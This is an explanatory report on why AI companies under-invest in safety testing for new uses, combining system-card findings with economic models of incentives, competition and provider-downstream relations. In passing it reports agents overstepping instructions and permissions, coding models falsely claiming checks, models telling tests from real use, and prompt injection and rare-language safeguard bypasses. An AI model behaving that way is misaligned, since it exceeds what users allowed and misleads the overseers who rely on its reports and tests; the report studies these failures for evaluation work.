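# Under-investment in safety and evaluation for new uses of AI

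## Deployment contexts and the safety work they require

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions, holding a conversation or operating a web browser. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, develop these models and sell them to the public and to other businesses. The companies test a model for safety before they release it, and often describe the tests and some of the results in a report called a system card.

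Customers also find uses that the developer did not plan for. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that "wasn't a primary focus" a year earlier. A company has little experience with a use like this, and little data or revenue from it. Its established customers supply most of its revenue and feedback, which gives it constant reasons to improve the parts of the product they use. Safety work may therefore focus on established uses and reach newer ones late or never.

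A *deployment context* is a combination of users, task, language, product and degree of autonomy in which people use an AI system. A *new use* is a deployment context that is recent, small or unplanned. The same behaviour can do much more harm in one context than in another. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, and the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but a danger in the home of a person who needs assistance. Yet most safety evaluations, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), examine isolated prompts and responses without considering a particular user or product.

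### One model in three settings

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes code, talks to teenagers and operates computers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all three uses, and the tests for each have little in common.

In coding, OpenAI looked for false reports, such as the model claiming to have checked something it had not, and for overreach, such as using privileged access without clear approval. A programmer can often catch either by running the code or reading the change.

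A chatbot can harm a distressed teenager through the conversation itself, and the teenager, though best placed to notice the harm, may be unable to. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18 and tests six areas separately, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For self-harm and violence, it also tests conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from several messages.

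When the model works in a browser, the harm comes from its actions. It may buy something, send a private file to the wrong person or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic email, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Astra produced a harmful or unauthorized outcome 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. The added instructions thus cut Sol's rate by more than half without any change to the model.

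The product around a model can matter even more in conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the model in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations through the bare programming interface that businesses use, and in 94% on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. The difference came from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The gap is larger than the margins of error, which are wide (14 and 7 percentage points). The system prompt did not help in long conversations about election manipulation, where the model scored 90% without it and 88% with it.

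### Providers, downstream firms and internal use

Anthropic is here both a *provider*, which develops a general-purpose model and sells access to it, and the operator of a consumer product. A *downstream firm* builds a product for a particular use on a provider's model. A firm that builds a companionship app on the bare interface starts nearer to 60% than to 94%, unless it writes protective instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to write them where users may be in distress, and requires businesses that serve minors to adopt additional safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) sets a broader limit, stating that the company does not intend the model for high-risk applications, such as autonomous decisions in medicine, law or finance, without human oversight and validation by experts in the field. Such statements assign the safety work to someone else, but they are not evidence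 that anyone has done it.

A company's internal use of a model is also a deployment context, but there are no outside customers to complain about problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before public release come too late for some harms. Before then, someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or an agent may pursue unintended goals inside the company's systems. METR therefore called for tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI has since taken a similar step. Before making Astra broadly available to its staff as a coding agent, it ran alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment.

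### The work a new use requires

Safety work for a new use starts with an AI company finding out that the use exists. The company then consults experts in the field, writes test cases, decides what result is good enough, changes the model or adds filters around it, and continues monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows what these steps involved in its work on mental health.

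The conversations were hard to detect because they are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At such rates, a detector sensitive enough to be useful also flags many harmless conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. They agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, which limits the precision of any test built on their judgement.

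OpenAI then assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area, retrained the model, expanded access to crisis hotlines and routed some sensitive conversations to safer models. Automated scoring gave these results for the versions of August and October 2025, which came out seven weeks apart:

| Area | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
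| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health emergencies | 27% | 92% |

Scores started highest for suicide and self-harm, where OpenAI had worked for longer. This fits the idea that protection depends on earlier attention, but the starting scores are only suggestive because the three test sets may differ in difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists the sets for emotional reliance and mental health as new. Clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired responses than with the older GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than in the automated scores.

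The pass mark is the least settled part. OpenAI chose conversations that its models handled badly, to leave room to measure progress, so a score of 92% on that set does not show whether the product is safe enough. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue from their experience at Microsoft that no universal passing score exists. One verified failure may justify a repair even if nobody knows how common it is. A decision to release requires broader evidence about the particular product, its intended users and the means of responding when something goes wrong.

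Once the tests exist, developers can reuse them for later releases with little extra work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, its standard pre-release review already covered mental health and emotional reliance.

### What carries over from one use to another

Palia and colleagues write that a product can inherit a model's weakness without inheriting the safety result. A model's strong resistance to hostile instructions in a general test does not by itself show that an assistant built on it will protect confidential information once it can search a company's files and send email. But strict access controls may make some of the model's failures harmless. To reuse a safety result, a company has to compare the old configuration with the new one and explain why the differences do not affect the failure in question.

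OpenAI faced this problem when it launched *dots*, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. Dots pick up recurring work and follow up by email or text message without being asked. OpenAI reused some of Astra's test results, repeated other tests in the new setting and wrote several new ones.

| Part of the safety work | Treatment for dots | Result |
|---|---|---|
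| Ratings of biological, chemical and cyber capability | Carried over | Same ratings as Astra |
| Monitoring for misuse | Carried over, then checked | Similar block rates in both products |
| Tests of obeying restrictions and of honesty | Repeated with simulated working times of up to a year | Little change |
| Rules on when to ask the user | Rewritten | Revised again after human testers found weaknesses |
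| Repeated hostile emails | New test | No successful attack in 100 runs of 500 emails, a third of them hostile |
| Permissions or scope that change during a task | New test | 45 of 49 cases passed |
| Long series of related tasks | New test | Moderate overreach in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten |

The most useful finding, in the last row, is that the agent overstepped its instructions more often as tasks accumulated, for instance by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. A test made up of single tasks could not have revealed this.

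Measurements of a model's capabilities generally carry over to new uses, since a model with enough chemistry knowledge to help a poisoner has it in every product. Anything that depends on who the users are, how long they use the system, or what it can access needs at least a fresh check. A change of medium can require new categories of test. For a voice model, OpenAI had testers try child-like voices, impersonation and distorted audio, none of which arises in typed conversation. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests in seven languages, so a Swahili speaker has to rely on the assumption that the results extend to Swahili. Such assumptions sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompts in a language uncommon in the training data can bypass safeguards.

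### The steps before release

Companies differ in detail, but the release process that OpenAI described in May 2025 is a reasonable guide to the main steps:

- Offline tests run the model on fixed sets of questions to measure its skill, usefulness and personality.
- Expert trials have experienced staff talk to the model at length and report what seems wrong.
- Safety evaluations test whether a system behaves harmfully or fails to protect people in defined situations.
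- Red teaming has people or automated systems attack the model in search of failures that nobody has defined yet. OpenAI reserved it for its most advanced models and for risky new products.
- A/B tests give two versions to different users and compare their ratings or behaviour.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was overly flattering. At the time, its *release-blocking evaluations* (those whose failure stops a release) dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. Experts' impressions were advisory. This arrangement protects ordinary users from bad answers less well than it protects other people from malicious users. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat excessive flattery as grounds for blocking a launch.

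Unlike the other steps, an A/B test exposes real customers to the new version, so OpenAI ran its safety checks first. The test mainly measures what those customers like and how much they use the product, not whether it is good for them or how it affects other people.

Even after many tests, a developer still has to judge whether to launch. OpenAI launched dots while it was still working on known vulnerabilities, because attacks needed considerable preparation and were often hard to reproduce.

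### Under-investment, safety gaps and unpublished tests

*Under-investment* means spending less on safety than would be worthwhile if all the harm avoided were counted, including harm the company does not pay for. Suppose tests cost $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm, of which only $500,000 would reach the company as lost sales, fines or damages. The company saves money by skipping the tests, but society as a whole is worse off. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of market failure in AI. If a system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the product's price does not reflect.

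A *safety gap* is a difference between contexts in how well a system protects people. It does not prove under-investment, because there may be no known way to close it, or closing it may cost more than the harm is worth. The gap between 60% and 94% in Anthropic's tests could reflect a sensible division of labour if downstream firms write better instructions for their own users than the provider could, or neglect if those firms do nothing. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. A company can also under-invest without a safety gap, by spending too little on protection in every context.

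Third, a company may run a test and not publish the result, sometimes with good reason. OpenAI's internal safeguards report on dots, for example, contains details that could help attackers. A published test may also be poor. Reviews of system cards therefore show what companies disclose, and comparative tests show gaps. Showing under-investment requires evidence about costs, about harm and who bears it, or about what companies do when those incentives change.

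### The case for learning from release

A company is not always at fault when a use goes untested. General-purpose models have so many uses that no test programme could cover them all, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the basic limits of testing before release. Palia and colleagues add that realistic users and rare interactions may not be observable until a product is in use. For example, at the rate OpenAI estimated, a trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice, particularly on subtle matters such as tone. Testing for uses that never catch on would also waste money, even by a standard that counts all harm.

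This is a good argument where early harm is small, visible and reversible. It is much weaker for a person in crisis, who may be pleased with a dangerous answer and never report it. It also does not justify leaving a use untested once a company's own records show that the use is common. Learning from release also costs money, because privacy duties restrict how far a company may read its users' conversations. It may have to pay for studies with consenting users, de-identified records or simulated conversations, and Palia and colleagues warn that these substitutes can lose the details that made the real conversations informative.

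## Economic reasons to put established customers first

A company that considers safety work on one use of its model has to compare the cost of the work with the harm it would prevent. Let *H* be the harm from that use in a year, *e* the fraction of it that the work would prevent, and *F* the yearly cost of the work, with any one-off expense spread over the years in which the results stay useful. The company pays for only part of the harm, through lost sales, a worse reputation, damages or fines. That part, as a fraction of the whole, is the *borne share*, *s*. The work pays for the company if

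*e × s × H > F*

and for society as a whole if

*e × H > F*.

The figures below are invented.

| | Established use | New use | New use with less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm (*H*) | $20m | $20m | $4m |
| Fraction prevented (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Borne share (*s*) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of the work (*F*) | $3m | $5m | $5m |
| Saving to the company (*e × s × H*) | $6m | $1m | $0.2m |
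| Saving to society (*e × H*) | $10m | $10m | $2m |
| Company's choice | Invest | Decline | Decline |
| Best choice for society | Invest | Invest | Decline |

The established use and the new use in the middle column cause equal harm, and safety work is equally effective in both. The company spends $3 million on the established use because that saves it $6 million. It doesn't spend $5 million on the new use because that would save it only $1 million, although the work would spare people $10 million of harm. If the new use causes only $4 million of harm, skipping the work is also right for society, since the work would cost more than the harm it prevents. An outsider who knows only that the company never tested the new use can't tell which case applies.

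The condition describes a company that cares only about money. If staff also care about the harm itself, the effect is the same as if the company bore a larger share of the harm. Legal measures can increase that share directly.

### Why new uses look like poor investments

The borne share is low when the people harmed are not customers, such as people who appear in faked intimate images, because they have no subscription to cancel. It is also low when harm is hard to trace. Suppose a company pays for 60% of any harm that people connect with its product. If they connect every case, the borne share is 0.6, but if they connect only one case in six, it is 0.1. The two uses in the table could therefore be subject to the same laws and have equally demanding customers, and differ only in how easy the harm is to trace.

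A business knows what happened when its coding agent deletes a database, and it can switch to another provider. But if someone withdraws from friends during a year of conversations with a chatbot, they may have had several reasons, and nobody, including them, can say how much the chatbot contributed.

New uses also tend to have fewer users over whom to spread the cost of safety work. Hiring clinicians and writing test cases costs about as much for 100,000 users as for 100 million. Suppose the harm averages $20 per user per year and the other figures are those of the new use in the table. Society gains from the work once the use has more than 500,000 users, but the company gains only above 5 million. The use can therefore grow tenfold without protection that would be worth its cost to society. A use that serves speakers of a small language may never reach 5 million users, even though each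 of them may face the same risk as anyone else. A company that doubts a use will last can also count on fewer years over which to spread the cost.

Finally, the company has to act on its own estimate of the harm, and for a new use that estimate rests on few reports. If one conversation in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, a company that reads 1,000 at random still has a 37% chance of finding no such case. A larger study costs money, which the company must commit before it knows whether the use warrants one. A use that seems harmless may therefore never get the testing that could show otherwise. Testing before release only partly solves this, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, and dangerous behaviour can then go unnoticed. A company can also overestimate a harm. After a widely reported tragedy, it may spend heavily on the kind of harm in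 the news and neglect a more common one.

### Quality set for the marginal buyer

A company can supply too little safety even when all the benefit would go to its own paying customers. The classic argument is in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975), which deals with a monopolist that chooses both price and quality.

When a company that charges everyone the same price improves its product, it can raise the price only by what its least committed customer will pay for the improvement. Economists call this customer the *marginal buyer*. The others, who would have stayed at a higher price, are *inframarginal*. Suppose a safety improvement costs $3 per customer per month. The marginal buyer, a programmer close to switching to another product, values it at $1, while the average customer values it at $5. The company can add only $1 to the price without losing the programmer, so it leaves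 the improvement out, even though its customers as a group would gain more than the improvement costs.

In symbols, let *P(x, q)* be the price at which the company can sell *x* subscriptions of quality *q*, let *P<sub>q</sub>* be the rise in that price when quality rises slightly, and let *C<sub>q</sub>* be the cost of the slight rise in quality. The company improves quality until

*x · P<sub>q</sub>(x, q) = C<sub>q</sub>*,

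whereas the best quality for the same number of subscribers satisfies

*∫₀ˣ P<sub>q</sub>(v, q) dv = C<sub>q</sub>*.

The company's calculation multiplies the marginal buyer's valuation by the number of buyers, while the integral adds up what each buyer would pay. Spence points out that prices carry no information about that total, so a regulator who wanted to correct the company's choice would have to find out the average valuation some other way.

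The error can run in either direction. If the marginal buyers are hospitals or cautious parents who will subscribe only once the product is safe enough, the company has reason to supply more safety than its average customer wants. *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) reworked Spence's model and identified a kind of quality that a monopolist undersupplies under fairly ordinary assumptions about cost. Sibly's example is water pressure. A household values high pressure in case of fire but does not use more water because of it, so the company earns nothing extra by providing it. Similarly, many people would be glad that a chatbot protected users in a crisis, but few would chat more as a result. One of the cost assumptions under which Sibly's result holds is that the cost of quality simply adds to the cost of quantity. This assumption often fits when one customer's use of the quality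 leaves just as much for everyone else, which is roughly true of a safety-trained model because the company can offer it to any number of people.

Spence's monopolist gives every customer the same quality. Sibly (2007) examined a monopolist that has to do so for reasons of cost or politics. In related work, Sibly found that if such a firm cannot charge different groups different prices, it shifts quality towards the type of customer that dominates its decisions. An AI company that trains one model for programmers, students and lonely people is in much the same position, although it can apply stricter rules to teenagers or write different standing instructions for each product.

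Other assumptions fit AI less well. Several companies compete for the same customers, many users pay nothing, and buyers cannot easily judge how safe a chatbot is. A buyer who overlooks a danger will not pay even the $1 in the example. Spence's argument also leaves out harm to third parties, which adds to the shortfall he describes.

### How large customers steer investment

Spence treats the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, managers compete for engineers and money, and the demands of large customers influence who wins. *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) presents a model of this process based on a study of disk drive makers. Established firms led in difficult technologies that their existing customers wanted, but often failed with simpler ones that were at first useful only in emerging markets. Projects without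 customers made little progress because support and resources went to projects for powerful customers.

Bower and Christensen's 1995 article for managers, *Disruptive Technologies*, illustrates the steps with Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives. Its engineers had built prototypes of a smaller drive by 1985. The marketing staff showed them to the company's main customers, desktop computer makers who wanted more storage rather than a smaller drive. Managers then lowered their sales forecasts and shelved the project. Each step was reasonable for people whose job was to serve those customers. Bower and Christensen stress that the firms they studied were well run and had the money and technical skill to respond.

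Applied to AI safety, the theory predicts that a company will do difficult work that large customers ask for, such as protecting business agents from hostile emails, before easier work that no large customer requests. A manager who proposes testing a model for companionship cannot name a buyer who has asked for it. Seagate had to make a new disk drive to enter the new market, but a general-purpose model can reach new users without the company deciding to serve them. The company gains these customers at little cost, so it does not see its neglect as a missed opportunity, and it can notice the neglect without a rival overtaking it first.

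The evidence for the theory is mixed even in business, the field it was developed for. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports experts' assessments of 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had chosen as illustrations. Only seven (9%) had all four elements of the theory. Much of the mismatch involves elements that do not matter for safety, such as whether the established firm floundered or whether its products had become better than customers needed. The relevant element is whether the firm could have responded but did not. In 30 cases (39%), the experts disputed that established firms had been able to respond. Regulation, for example, prevented US airlines from competing on price until 1978. Likewise, some uses of AI may be untested because suitable experts or methods are scarce, and customer pressure may have little to do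 with it.

A firm that launches a new product may lose sales of its old one, which economists call cannibalisation. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimates that this explains at least 57% of the difference in innovation between established firms and newcomers in the disk drive industry, leaving less of the difference to be explained by customer power. Cannibalisation has no close counterpart in safety testing, since testing a model for companionship does not take sales from a coding product. If cannibalisation was the main cause in disk drives, that industry is correspondingly weak evidence about AI safety.

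### Measured work and unmeasured work

A company whose leaders want safe products can still neglect safety because of how it rewards its staff. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the case of an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

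Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case of this with a model of a home-renovation contractor. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a careless job is worthless. The contractor finds an hour spent on speed as burdensome as an hour spent on care, so even a small bonus for speed leads the contractor to spend every hour on it. Without a bonus, the contractor is still willing to work some hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so can divide them as the client wishes. The best contract therefore pays only a fixed wage.

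In less extreme cases, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with

*B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)*.

*B₁* and *B₂* are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. *C₁₂* describes how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and *C₂₂* describes how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes burdensome. The bonus should be smaller when the unmeasured task is more valuable and when the two tasks compete more for the worker's time. If the tasks help each other, *C₁₂* is negative and rewarding the measured task improves both.

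This argument fits AI companies best where product teams are judged on metrics such as weekly users and ratings, because no metric captures how a year of conversations affects someone's life. It fits less well where safety and usefulness improve together. For example, a model that is better at detecting when a user is joking may make fewer needless refusals and also detect more real distress. The argument also assumes that the employer values the unmeasured task. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, its leaders may accept the neglect, and better pay schemes would not fix it.

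Holmstrom and Milgrom present evidence from ordinary businesses as consistent with their theory, without claiming that it is proof. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of additional sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. The suggested reason is that a franchisee owns the business, so already cares about its long-term value, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

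Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive remedies. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that no one has to choose between them. A safety team without growth targets is one example. The employer can also restrict competing activities instead of paying for the neglected one. A release-blocking evaluation does something similar, because a product team cannot meet its launch date by skipping the test. But such a test turns one part of safety into measured work, so the same crowding out can happen within a safety team. Staff have good reason to improve scores on existing tests, most of which cover familiar uses, and less reason to look into a use that has no test yet.

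### Damage to the whole brand

A common objection is that a scandal over one product also hurts a company's other products. For example, a death linked to a companion chatbot may lead a bank to reconsider its contract for a coding assistant from the same company. But the share of harm that a company bears already includes damage to its reputation, so the objection amounts to a claim that companies and their critics underestimate that share for new uses.

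For the new use in the table, the work saves the company $1 million, which is $4 million short of breaking even. If the work also halves the chance of a scandal, it breaks even when the original yearly chance multiplied by the loss is $8 million, such as a 1% chance of losing $800 million. Those figures are believable for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and they would justify the work even if the company had no concern for society.

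But a scandal threatens a company's brand only if people can trace it to the company and its customers care. Greater isolation among a million users may do more harm than one death and never become news. A brand therefore protects people best against shocking events with an obvious cause. In a model by Klein and Leffler, discussed by the economist Rasmusen, reputation keeps sellers honest about quality that buyers cannot see in advance only if the price exceeds the costs that the seller could avoid by leaving the market. Otherwise, the seller has no future profit to lose. An AI company may lose little or nothing when a free user leaves, so the pressure to maintain quality has to come from how paying customers react.

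Some of the damage from a scandal also falls on competitors, because a buyer who reads about one dangerous chatbot may become wary of all of them. A company that pays to prevent a scandal therefore protects its rivals' sales too, but it has no reason to count that benefit.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability and gives it a competitive advantage. This is plausible where buyers ask for the documents, as a hospital or a bank might. The comparison with aviation is less helpful for AI companionship, because investigators can usually establish why an aircraft crashed, and airlines know which manufacturer to blame. A company may even fear that testing a new use will record a problem that it then has to fix or defend in court.

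### Transfer from general safety training

Another reply is that a company need not work on every use separately. If a model has learned through general training to avoid encouraging self-harm or exceeding its permissions, some of that behaviour will carry over to uses that nobody tested. When a company considers work on a specific use, *H* should therefore include only the harm that remains after general training.

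The share of harm that general training prevents can determine whether safety work specific to a new use is worthwhile. Suppose the new use would cause $20 million of harm without any safety training. If general training prevents 80% of that, $4 million remains, as in the last column of the table, and the company is right to decline the specific work. If it prevents 20%, $16 million remains, and spending $5 million on specific work would save society $8 million. Doing the specific work and declining it are equally good when general training prevents half the harm.

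OpenAI's tests of its dots agents showed that the amount of transfer varies with the kind of failure. A company that relies on transfer without checking it is guessing at the most important number in the calculation. A check can be much cheaper than full safety work. A few hundred realistic conversations in a new language can reveal that a safeguard has largely stopped working, though they are too few to measure a rare failure precisely. If the result is good, the company saves most of the $5 million and has evidence to justify doing so.

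### When waiting is worthwhile

The most defensible reason to delay safety and evaluation work on new uses is that releasing a system provides information. Governments face a similar choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm.

Suppose that safety work has a one-time cost of $12 million and prevents half the harm from when it is done until the end of a three-year period. The harm is probably $4 million a year, but there is a one-in-four chance that it is $20 million. Society will know which after one year of use. It can invest now, or wait a year and invest only if the harm proves to be the higher figure. The table shows the average gain to society after subtracting the cost. In the second row, the higher figure is $60 million a year instead of $20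 million.

| Harm per year in the bad case | Invest now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $0 | $2m |
| $60m | $15m | $12m |

Waiting is better in the first row because it avoids spending $12 million on a problem that will probably turn out to be small, and this benefit outweighs the harm suffered in the meantime. In the second row, acting now is better because the year of harm outweighs the value of the information gained by waiting.

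Measuring every harm in money, as such a calculation does, hides the fact that some harms cannot be reversed. A company can refund a customer whose agent ordered the wrong goods, but it cannot undo a suicide or recall an intimate image once strangers have copied it. When a company learns about irreversible harms by releasing a product, some people are permanently harmed, and they have seldom agreed to take that risk. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, as with help in making a weapon, there may be no smaller incidents to learn from first. For less severe harms, a limited release can provide much of the same information while exposing fewer people.

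The same figures show why a company's reasons for waiting deserve scrutiny. With a borne share of 0.1, the company would not invest after a year even if it learned that the harm was $60 million. Over the remaining two years, the work would prevent $60 million of harm, but the company would save only $6 million, half of what the work costs. It would describe its inaction as waiting for evidence, perhaps sincerely, but nothing it could learn within the example's range would change its decision. A company that really is waiting for evidence can state in advance what it will monitor and which result will make it act.

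### Safety debt

Waiting is also less worthwhile if the work becomes more expensive. In the first row of the last table, the advantage of waiting disappears if a year's delay raises the cost from $12 million to $20 million. This can easily happen, because by then users may have formed habits that a safer version would disturb, and other firms may have built products on the behaviour that needs to change.

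*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) uses the term *safety debt* for what it would take to close the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. The term extends *technical debt*, which programmers use for the extra work that quick solutions create later. The paper argues that safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt because capabilities and contexts change unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, most of the harm falls on third parties, and adversaries or AI systems themselves may exploit the gaps.

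The third reason involves the borne share. A company with poorly written software deals with slow repairs and frustrated engineers every week, but much of the ongoing harm from safety debt falls on people outside the company, so the company feels little pressure to reduce it. The first reason matters most for new uses, because safeguards adequate for short questions can become inadequate when people start having year-long conversations, even if the company changes nothing.

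The comparison with debt has limits. A company knows what it owes a bank, but to know its safety debt it would need to know which approach each use requires, and for new uses this is often unsettled. A skipped test also adds nothing to the debt if the use disappears or general training turns out to cover it.

### Competition and release speed

Safety tests can delay a release, and a company with competitors can lose profit during the delay. Suppose the tests for the established use in the first table delay a release by two weeks, and each week the company loses $2 million in profit to a rival that launches first. The lost profit brings the full cost of testing to $7 million, which exceeds the $6 million the company would save, so it skips tests that it would otherwise have run. Society loses much less from the delay, because the customers who go to the rival still get a product. If all the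 companies waited two weeks, none would lose its place, but each one gains by releasing first.

A new use is even less likely than an established one to delay a launch, because it brings in so little of the revenue at stake. A company therefore tends to test established uses before release and new ones afterwards, when its staff may already be preparing the next model.

Direct evidence of this effect is thin. In April 2025 the trade publication Techstrong.ai reported in *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* that OpenAI and Google had launched models without safety reports as releases accelerated. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 had no report because it was not a frontier model. These launches fit the argument about speed, but the companies may have tested the models without publishing the results, or may have judged that the models added little risk.

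Competition can also improve safety. A rival may serve a group that the large companies neglect, for example with a chatbot designed for teenagers, and parents may pay for it. Companies also have some reason to share safety methods, since a competitor's scandal hurts them too and sharing lowers everyone's costs. But a company wins customers through safety only if they can recognise it. Most people who try two chatbots will never notice that one mishandles one crisis in 100 and the other one in 1,000.

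## Models of AI providers and the firms that build on them

A new use often reaches people through a downstream firm, so two companies decide how much safety work it gets. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear that the Singapore toymaker FoloToy had built on an OpenAI model. The toy told testers how to find and light matches and discussed sexual matters at length. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its usage policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended because of its sexually explicit AI* reported that FoloToy stopped selling its toys and began a safety audit of every product. OpenAI had a rule against endangering minors, and FoloToy knew that its customers were children, but both companies acted only after outsiders tested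 the toy.

### Who is able to do the work

A provider can retrain the model and spread the cost over all its customers, while a downstream firm knows its users and controls the product around the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that providers are unlikely to foresee every way other firms will modify a model, and that those firms may know too little about the model to identify the risks they add. A firm can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when it adapts the model for a legitimate purpose.

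Better communication would help, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's. In that case, neither company has anything to disclose until the product is in use. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that a firm that has to explain its product's predictions cannot examine the provider's model as it would its own. It has to build on the provider's explanations, which makes its own explanations less reliable.

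For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing models and surveyed another 86. Half of the interviewees relied on their model suppliers to have prevented failures. In the survey, 27% gave low priority to testing for misuse, compared with 16% for testing the model's own behaviour. Respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important of eight concerns, although it played a part in 31% of the 874 cases Gao and colleagues took from a public database of AI incidents.

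The mismatch is only suggestive, because the samples are small and many of the incidents come from fields, such as self-driving cars, in which few of the respondents worked. The reasons developers gave are more informative. About 83% agreed that a shortage of staff made it hard to deal with failures, and 74% said the same of a shortage of money and time. A small firm may therefore leave safety to the provider because it has no alternative. Whether the provider does that work depends on what it gains from it.

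### A provider and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between a provider and a "domain specialist", a downstream firm that adapts the model to one field. The companies first agree how to split the revenue. The provider then brings the model to a safety level *β₀*, and the specialist raises it to *β₁*. In the simplest version, buyers pay only for safety, at *r* per unit of the final level. The provider receives a share *δ* of the revenue, and the profits of the provider (*G*) and the specialist (*D*) are

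*U<sub>G</sub> = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²*

*U<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²*.

The constants *c₀* and *c₁* set the cost of safety work for each company. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

The solution starts with the specialist, which moves last. It improves the product until one more unit of safety costs as much as its share of the extra revenue, so it adds *(1 − δ)r / 2c₁* to the safety level it receives from the provider, *β₀*. This amount does not depend on *β₀*, so the provider can expect each unit of safety it adds to raise final safety by one unit, and it chooses *β₀ = δr / 2c₀*.

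Suppose *r* is 2, the companies split revenue equally, and both cost constants are 1. The provider chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist adds 0.5, so final safety is 1.0. Each company receives revenue of 1 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

Now suppose that a regulator imposes a *safety floor*, a minimum level of safety, of 0.9 on the specialist alone. The product already exceeds this floor, but the provider now knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 even if the provider does nothing. The specialist would spend 0.81 to do so and receive 0.9 in revenue, so it would stay in business with a profit of 0.09. The provider would receive 0.9 and spend nothing, which is better than its previous 0.75. It therefore cuts its safety work to zero, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

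The table compares this floor with others.

| Floor | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Specialist 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Provider 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Provider 1.0, specialist 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

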